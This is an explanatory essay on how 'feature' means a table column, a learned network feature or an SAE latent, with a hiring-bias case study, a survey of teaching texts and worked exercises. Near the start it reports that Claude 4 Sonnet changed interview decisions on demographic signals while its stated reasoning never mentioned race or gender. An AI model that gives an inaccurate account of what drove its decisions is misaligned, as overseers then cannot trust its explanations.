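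A text has no column to delete. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, real résumés and asked whether to interview the candidates. Versions of the same résumé differed only in the name, which suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate. With a simple prompt that warned against bias, the interview rates hardly differed. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture description, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12%, consistently favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

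The researchers then took anonymised résumés and added one line listing the candidate as a member of a college's alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, to signal a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory to signal a white one. The four colleges had broadly similar academic standing, and each historically Black college was in the same city or region as one of the other two. The open-weight models in this test favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, although the résumés did not state anyone's race. The test did not cover gender, which the researchers signalled through names in the other experiments.

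The models' written reasoning did not show that demographic signals had affected their decisions. In the name experiments, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside the open-weight models. From a separate set of artificial texts, they took the average activation for each group and used the difference, after rescaling it, to find a direction u for race and another for gender. While the model read a résumé, they changed each activation v to

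v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where b is halfway between the two groups' average positions along u. If those averages are 4 and 2, for instance, an activation that scores 4.5 along u moves to 3, and so does one that scores 1. The rest of the activation stays the same. They did this for both directions, at every token and in every layer, and the differences in interview rates fell to below 2.5% in all cases and usually below 1%.

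The result for colleges is the most informative. The researchers had derived the race direction from texts in which names signalled race, yet changing it also reduced the bias from college affiliations. The simplest explanation is that a Black-sounding name and a historically Black college affect the same learned feature. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college may also signal prestige, region or academic focus, and they treat the transfer from names to colleges as their strongest evidence that race was involved. It is good evidence, but a direction fitted to names might also include other associations that names and colleges share.

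Even this intervention may leave the learned feature partly in place. Barez and colleagues caution that a model may also represent the same concept in other ways. Karvonen and Marks wanted to neutralise the effect of race and gender on the decisions, not to remove everything the models associate with them. They also report that Nguyen and Tan erased a set of race-related directions from two smaller models, but removed only about half of the bias and found that the method transferred poorly between prompt templates.

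The intervention also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than half a percentage point for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Gemma 3. The simpler method of setting the directions to zero had left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The opposite inference is also wrong. A network may use a learned feature for gender in other tasks, such as choosing pronouns, without that feature affecting its hiring decisions. The one-proxy lender's model represents only district and still produces unequal ratings. An accurate report would therefore state which column or words were removed, how well a probe can still read the attribute from the activations, and how much the decisions differ between groups, since none of these can be inferred from the others.

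### Mistake 7: a learned feature always describes the input, never the coming output

In a table, the inputs and the target have separate columns, so a feature in the first sense always describes the case, not the answer. Some definitions make it easy to assume the same of learned features. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which applies mechanistic interpretability to networks that learn one task after another, defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes. Barez and colleagues' definition is broader because it also covers the expression of a concept, and a model can express a concept that its input does not contain.

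In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran, a philosophy student gave Llama 3.1 8B a list that paired "man" with "woman", "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress", and ended with "pilot". The logit lens ranked "steward" highly in several layers before the last layer produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Neither word was in the prompt. The activations seem easier to describe by what the model might write next than by what it had read. But the logit lens is approximate, and a later layer can overwrite a word that ranks highly in an earlier one.

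Treating a latent as a description of the input, like a column in a table, can lead to the wrong label. Suppose a latent is active at the end of "The Eiffel Tower is in", "The capital of France is" and "The Louvre is a museum in". Someone who looks only at these texts may label it "facts about France". But if strengthening the latent makes the model write "Paris" in a text about gardening, and the latent is inactive when the model is about to write "Lyon", then "the next word is Paris" is a better label.

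The input determines what the model will write, so "this text will probably continue with Paris" is also a property of the input. But every activation describes the input in this sense, so calling a learned feature a property of the input doesn't distinguish it from other learned features. Reporting both the inputs that activate a latent and the outputs it makes more likely is more useful.

### Mistakes in the other direction

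Readers who come from mechanistic interpretability may mistake a SHAP score for evidence about what a network represents. Networks A and B have the same column scores but different hidden units, so we cannot use the scores to tell them apart. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes attribution from interpretability, which it defines as how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from the model's structure.

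A column with a large SHAP score may not have a learned feature of its own. Suppose a network's only hidden unit computes income minus debts, in thousands, and the network outputs that value. The activation is 30 for an applicant with an income of 50 and debts of 20, and also for one with an income of 40 and debts of 10, so no probe on that unit can recover income. Yet with a baseline of zeros, the first applicant's SHAP scores are 50 for income and −20 for debts.

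Another mistake is to set a table column to zero in order to remove it. This makes sense for a latent, but in a table zero is usually a value like any other. Setting temperature to zero gives the bicycle model a freezing day, and setting income to zero describes an applicant who earns nothing.

People used to asking about concepts may also read one column's score as the importance of a whole concept. Kaur and colleagues included two columns, "Education" and "EducationNum", that held the same information, so each could seem less important than education was to the model. Only 3 of the 11 data scientists they watched noticed the problem.

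A researcher who has changed activations and observed the effect may mistake a column's score for a similar causal result. "Local Additive Feature Attribution" notes that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, which become causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. An applicant who knows how the model responds to a lower debt figure still cannot tell from this what would happen if they repaid the debt, because repayment might also change their savings or account balance.

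### Where the analogy helps

Comparing the two kinds of feature is useful for planning experiments. Whether the feature is a column or a latent, a researcher has to decide what to change, what to replace it with and which output to measure. A column's score can change with the baseline, and the result of changing a latent can likewise depend on whether the experimenter sets it to zero or to its average. Two columns with the same information can divide the credit between them, as can two latents that split one concept, so it is worth testing such pairs together.

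It can also make people more careful about columns. To imitate a common way of filling in missing data, Kaur and colleagues replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age. The column was still labelled "Age", but it no longer recorded these people's ages, and the model predicted unusually high incomes at 38. Only 4 of the 11 data scientists noticed. One of the others saw that 38 had the strongest positive influence on income, could not say why, and decided that it made sense. A researcher who routinely tests a latent's label against examples that might contradict it would have had reason to check the rows where age was 38.

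## How do textbooks and courses use the word, and what keeps the meanings apart?

Most students first meet "feature" in an introductory course, where it means an input. ICTP's *Introduction to Machine Learning* defines a feature as a column in the table that represents the dataset, and lists "predictor", "variable", "input", "attribute" and "covariate" as synonyms. Teachers also use the word for images, which have no columns. In *Neural Networks*, an Oxford lecture, Kanari (2025) counts a 28 × 28 pixel image as 784 features once the pixels are laid out in a single row. Students who go on to mechanistic interpretability will find the word applied to edges, car wheels and legal language.

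### A guide that uses both meanings

Molnar's guide defines a feature as a column, but uses the word differently in its part on neural networks. The introduction to that part, *Deep Learning*, explains that most of the guide's other methods are meant for tables, then lists techniques for finding out which features a network has learned.

One of these techniques, in the chapter "Learned Features", is feature visualisation. It searches for the input x that makes a chosen unit as active as possible:

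x* = argmax h(x)

where h(x) is the unit's activation. For an image network, the result is a picture, perhaps of something like a dog's snout. Molnar points out that the same search would work on a network for tables, but that people might no longer call it feature visualisation, because the "feature" would then be a tabular input. His example is a network that predicts credit defaults from the number of prior credits, the number of mobile contracts, the address and dozens of other columns. The learned feature of a neuron, he writes, would be "a certain combination of the dozens of features". The first "feature" in that sentence is something the neuron computes, and the second is a column.

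This short account explains well how the two are related, but the search would be less informative for a table than for images. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2c − m − 3), where c is the number of prior credits and m the number of mobile contracts, and both range from 0 to 10. The most activating row has ten credits and no contracts, with an activation of 17. That row shows that credits raise the activation and contracts lower it, but not how many contracts offset one credit. We need the formula or other rows to learn that an applicant with three credits and two contracts and an applicant with four of each both give an activation of 1.

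Molnar's chapter also shows how loosely names can fit learned features. Network Dissection, a method by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, compares the image areas that activate a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same weights across the image) with areas that people have labelled as showing a concept. It divides the area of overlap by the total area the two cover, and counts the channel as a detector of that concept if the result exceeds 0.04. By this test, 95 channels in the image network VGG detect dogs, and 193 of the 512 channels in one of its layers match no labelled concept. Columns in a table, by contrast, usually each have their own name.

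The passage on tables comes from an earlier edition. Molnar's preface to the third edition, published in 2025, lists four new chapters, two on methods and two introductory, and none is about mechanistic interpretability. According to its *Introduction*, the book still has one part on neural networks and another on terminology. It groups most of its other methods as model-agnostic, meaning they work with any model. SHAP and LIME belong in that group, while most of mechanistic interpretability would count as model-specific because it requires access to a network's activations or weights. This grouping helps a newcomer place the field, but it doesn't separate the two meanings of "feature", as the studies of TabPFN showed.

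### How courses introduce learned features

*Observational Methods* is a chapter in the AI safety textbook of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation. It defines a feature as "a pattern of the input data that the network learns to detect". Its examples include eyes and fruit for image models, and DNA sequences and Hebrew text for transformers. A "vocabulary reminder" distinguishes features from circuits and from feature maps, which are the outputs of a convolutional layer, but does not mention the columns of a table.

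The definition combines a property of the input with the network's ability to detect it, and the chapter later switches between these two meanings. Its summary describes polysemanticity as occurring when "individual neurons or features in a neural network respond to multiple, seemingly unrelated concepts". But the chapter defines a feature as one specific pattern, so a feature could not respond to several unrelated ones, though a neuron could. Later, the chapter describes a probe as testing whether a network's activations represent a "concept or feature", which makes the feature a property of the input again.

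The fifth lecture of the University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* course (2025) uses both of the main meanings. Its slides begin by contrasting "feature/concept importance" with the importance of training examples. About fifty slides later, the lecturers use the same two words for what a sparse autoencoder extracts, now putting them in quotation marks without explaining why.

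The slide also calls a latent's strength the "contribution" of its direction, meaning how much it contributes to rebuilding the activation. A student who has just learned about importance scores could easily think it means contribution to the model's output, which a later slide lists as a separate application. A sentence explaining the difference would help.

ARENA, a training programme for technical AI safety research, uses the word more strictly. *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders*, a guide to its exercises, mostly uses "features" for what a toy model stores and "latents" for the units of an SAE. Students first train toy models on artificial data and then check whether an SAE recovers all five known features. With a real language model, they have no list of known features to check the latents against, so they can see why the two need separate names.

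An unofficial ARENA companion, arena-in-12-weeks' *SAEs on real models*, reports that ARENA strictly distinguishes features from latents. A feature is a property of the underlying data, such as "mentions a bridge", and a latent is a direction that the SAE learned. The companion soon departs from this usage, calling a page of information about one latent a "feature dashboard" and asking students to find "one feature that looks semantic". The ARENA guide also uses "feature" in two senses in one sentence, which explains that most features learned by real models are anticorrelated because any one input contains only a few features. The word first refers to what models learn, then to what texts and images contain.

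In his course notes, *Sparse Autoencoders*, Sankaran (2026) calls the elements of a dictionary "atoms". He shows that the size of a dictionary is a choice by generating data from two atoms and training an SAE with three. But he also refers to dictionary elements as features. The model can describe a London borough for which the SAE has no latent, and Sankaran concludes from this that "a feature can be present in an LLM" without being "associated with a feature in the SAE". The sentence would be much easier to follow if the second "feature" were "atom". An online teaching book, also called *Sparse Autoencoders*, explains that if the latents it calls features 47, 892 and 3,041 are active, those are the features present in the input. That conclusion needs a test, as the coffee and coffin example showed.

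| Teaching text | What "feature" means | Distinction drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Molnar | A column; later also what a unit has learned | Column and learned feature, in a passage on tables |
| *Observational Methods* | A pattern that the network learns to detect | Feature, circuit and feature map |
| University of Cambridge, fifth lecture | Something scored for importance; later, a direction found by an SAE | None stated |
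| ARENA, as reported by arena-in-12-weeks | A property of the data | Feature and latent |
| Sankaran | Something the model represents; also a dictionary element | Atom and the feature it is meant to represent |

Molnar's passage is the only one in the table that would help a student who expects "feature" to mean a column of data. The others address confusions within mechanistic interpretability, understandably, since their examples are images and texts.

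### Names for the separate meanings

Smith's proposal to call an element of an SAE a "latent" is the best established. DeepMind's interpretability team had already adopted this usage in the report on Gemma Scope, its collection of SAEs. A researcher following the proposal would write that a model has a linear representation of a Golden Gate Bridge feature and that a latent recovers it well.

The title of *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) depends on "latent" and "feature" being separate terms, since "Dense SAE features are features" would have sounded like a tautology. The paper examines latents that are active unusually often, which one might suspect are by-products of SAE training, and finds that they have functional roles in the language model.

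But "latent" also has several meanings. In an explainer by Google's PAIR team, "the latent" is the SAE's whole list of strengths, and each position in the list gets a feature label. The Cambridge slides use "latent activations" for the transformer's own activations, and *Latent Confusion*, a forum post about the word's many meanings, similarly uses "latent state" for the model's own activation. A teacher who adopts the term therefore has to define it, which takes only a sentence.

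"Atom" avoids this problem, but it suggests something that cannot be divided. A reader of Smith's post objected that dictionary elements do split in larger dictionaries, but conceded that physical atoms can be divided too.

Neither term separates columns from learned features. Calling a column an "input feature" would be clear in a course on tables, but Elhage and colleagues describe their toy models' data as having "sparse input features", which stand for properties that a real network might represent. In a language model, "input feature" could mean a token or a property such as being in French. "Column" avoids this ambiguity. It doesn't fit pixels or tokens, but these already have names. Of the synonyms in the ICTP course, "predictor" and "covariate" would also be safe, but "attribute" could be confused with Smith's use of it for a property of the input.

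Another option is to keep "feature" and always add a qualifier, as in "table feature", "learned feature" and "SAE feature". These phrases are easy to understand and consistent with the existing literature. But people tend to drop qualifiers after the first mention, and "SAE feature" still implies that the SAE has found a feature of the model. Without qualifiers, a sentence might read "feature 12 matches no feature in the table". Renaming only the SAE's elements gives "latent 12 matches no feature in the table", which still leaves the reader to work out what "feature" means. "Latent 12 matches no column" is clear even out of context. "Latent" and "column" therefore seem the better choice, with "learned feature" kept for whatever the network itself represents.

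### Reasons to keep the shared word

The best argument for using the same word is that both kinds of feature serve the same purpose. *Foundations of Computational Agents*, an AI textbook, uses the word for useful quantities created from raw inputs, whether an engineer designs them or a network learns them.

The loan-risk model shows that the same quantity can be a learned feature in one model and a column for another. Network A's last hidden unit is active only for applicants with both late payments and high debt. If the lender added a column that recorded this combination, a linear model could produce the same four outputs without any hidden units. A data scientist can also save a network's activations and train a second model on them, so that a neuron's activations in the first model become a column for the second.

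Researchers can also keep the word "feature" and state their doubts about it. In a January 2024 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers called the elements of their dictionaries features, but said they had no clear evidence that these were the "true features" and left open whether features are only a useful abstraction.

These are good reasons to teach how the two meanings are connected, and anyone who reads the literature has to know both. But the argument that engineered columns and hidden units do the same job does not extend to SAE latents. A model uses both columns and hidden units to make its predictions, whereas an SAE is usually trained afterwards, and the model makes its predictions without it.

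Recent papers have not settled on one usage. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, uses the term "latents", as do Leask and colleagues. Paulo and Belrose count latents but use "Features" in their title, and Ameisen and colleagues chose "features" deliberately. *Sparse Coding*, a list of research on SAEs and related methods, includes recent titles about "reasoning features" and "interpretable features". In the 2026 studies of TabPFN and similar models, "feature" usually means a column. ARENA has kept its vocabulary, and *New ARENA material*, which announces the programme's 2026 exercises, refers to "latent-to-latent gradients". These examples do not show which usage is more common, but Joshi and colleagues judged that "features" was still the dominant term for dictionary elements.

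Students will meet every usage, so they need practice telling them apart. The following three exercises are proposals, and nobody has tested whether they reduce the mistakes described earlier.

### Exercise 1: sort the uses of "feature"

Replace each numbered use with "column", "property of the input", "learned feature" or "latent".

> A lender's table has 20 features (1), and its network uses them to predict defaults. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder with 500 features (2) on one hidden layer. Feature 212 (3) is active for applicants who have recently moved house. A recent move is a feature (4) of many applicants who later default, though no column records it. The researchers also find a direction that tracks recent moves. Suppressing it changes the predicted risk, so they conclude that the network has a feature (5) for moving. In a SHAP chart, the top feature (6) is "years at current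 address".

| Use | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Column | It is part of the table |
| 2 | Latent | The researchers chose the number |
| 3 | Latent | The number identifies an element of the dictionary |
| 4 | Property of the input | It is a fact about the applicants, whether or not anything represents it |
| 5 | Learned feature | The network represents it, and changing it affects the output |
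| 6 | Column | SHAP scored the table's inputs |

Students may find it harder to decide whether latent 212 represents the learned feature in use 5, because the passage does not establish this. Both respond to recent moves, but the latent's direction may differ from the one the researchers suppressed. The researchers could measure the angle between the two directions, then set the latent to zero and see whether the predicted risk changes in a similar way. Students can also try to say how many features the network has. The passage mentions 20 columns and 500 latents and includes evidence for one learned feature, but it does not give the total number of learned features.

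### Exercise 2: explain one network twice

A bicycle-hire scheme predicts how many bookings people will cancel from two yes/no columns, rain (x₁) and strong wind (x₂). Its network has two hidden units:

u₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

u₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The prediction is 10 + 40u₁ − 40u₂. What are the columns' Shapley scores for a day with both rain and strong wind, using a day with neither as the baseline? What does each hidden unit contribute to that day's prediction? Can any probe on the hidden units detect whether it is raining?

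| Day | u₁ | u₂ | Predicted cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Rain only | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Wind only | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 50 |

Whichever column joins first adds 40 cancellations, and the other adds nothing, so each column scores 20. The hidden units contribute +80 and −40. Both explanations account for the same 40 cancellations above the baseline, but neither hidden unit's contribution equals a column's score.

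The network represents how many of the two kinds of bad weather are present. A day with only rain and a day with only wind therefore produce identical activations, so no probe can always identify rain. The rain column still has a positive score, even though the network has no separate learned feature for rain.

Students can then predict the results of two interventions. If the rain stops but the wind continues, the prediction stays at 50, despite rain's score of 20. If a researcher sets the hidden unit u₂ to zero on the original day, the prediction rises to 90. No combination of values in the two columns produces that output, so a researcher could not discover this effect by changing the weather in the table.

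### Exercise 3: delete a column and probe for it

In his discussion of bias, Molnar asks whether a network might have learned a "white skin" feature to predict salary. The question in this exercise is similar but concerns gender.

A company has a salary model with gender among its input columns. One unit in the first hidden layer copies that column, so a probe predicts gender with 100% accuracy. The company then deletes the column and retrains the network on the two that remain, working hours and department. A researcher trains a new probe on the new activations. The company's 200 employees are distributed as follows. What is the highest accuracy the new probe could reach on them?

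| Hours and department | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time, care | 40 | 5 |
| Part-time, technical | 20 | 15 |
| Full-time, care | 25 | 20 |
| Full-time, technical | 15 | 60 |

The correct answer is 72.5%. Everyone in the same row of the table has the same inputs and therefore the same activations, so the probe must make the same prediction for all of them. Its accuracy is highest when it predicts "woman" for the first three rows and "man" for the last, which is right for 40 + 20 + 25 + 60 = 145 of the 200 people. A student who thinks that deleting the column deletes the learned feature will answer 50%, the accuracy of guessing. One who thinks that the network can always recover the missing attribute may answer 100%.

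A linear probe can reach this figure if the hidden layer copies both remaining columns. If part-time and care are each coded as 1, the probe predicts "woman" whenever the two values add up to more than ½. The best accuracy is 70% if the layer keeps only working hours and 50% if it keeps neither column.

An accuracy of 72.5% would not show that the network had learned a feature for gender, because a classifier trained directly on the two remaining columns, hours and department, does equally well. The probe shows that the hidden layer retains information about gender, but the network may represent only those two columns.

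The probe's accuracy also does not measure how much the predictions differ between women and men. Suppose the network predicts a salary of 30,000 for everyone who works part-time and 40,000 for everyone who works full-time. The average prediction is then 34,000 for women and 38,000 for men, a gap of 4,000. If the network instead copied both columns into its hidden layer but gave them no weight in the output, the probe would still reach 72.5% and the gap would be zero. The gap of 4,000 does not by itself show that the model is unfair, since part-time staff work fewer hours. To judge fairness, the company would have to compare the predictions for women and men who do similar work for similar hours.
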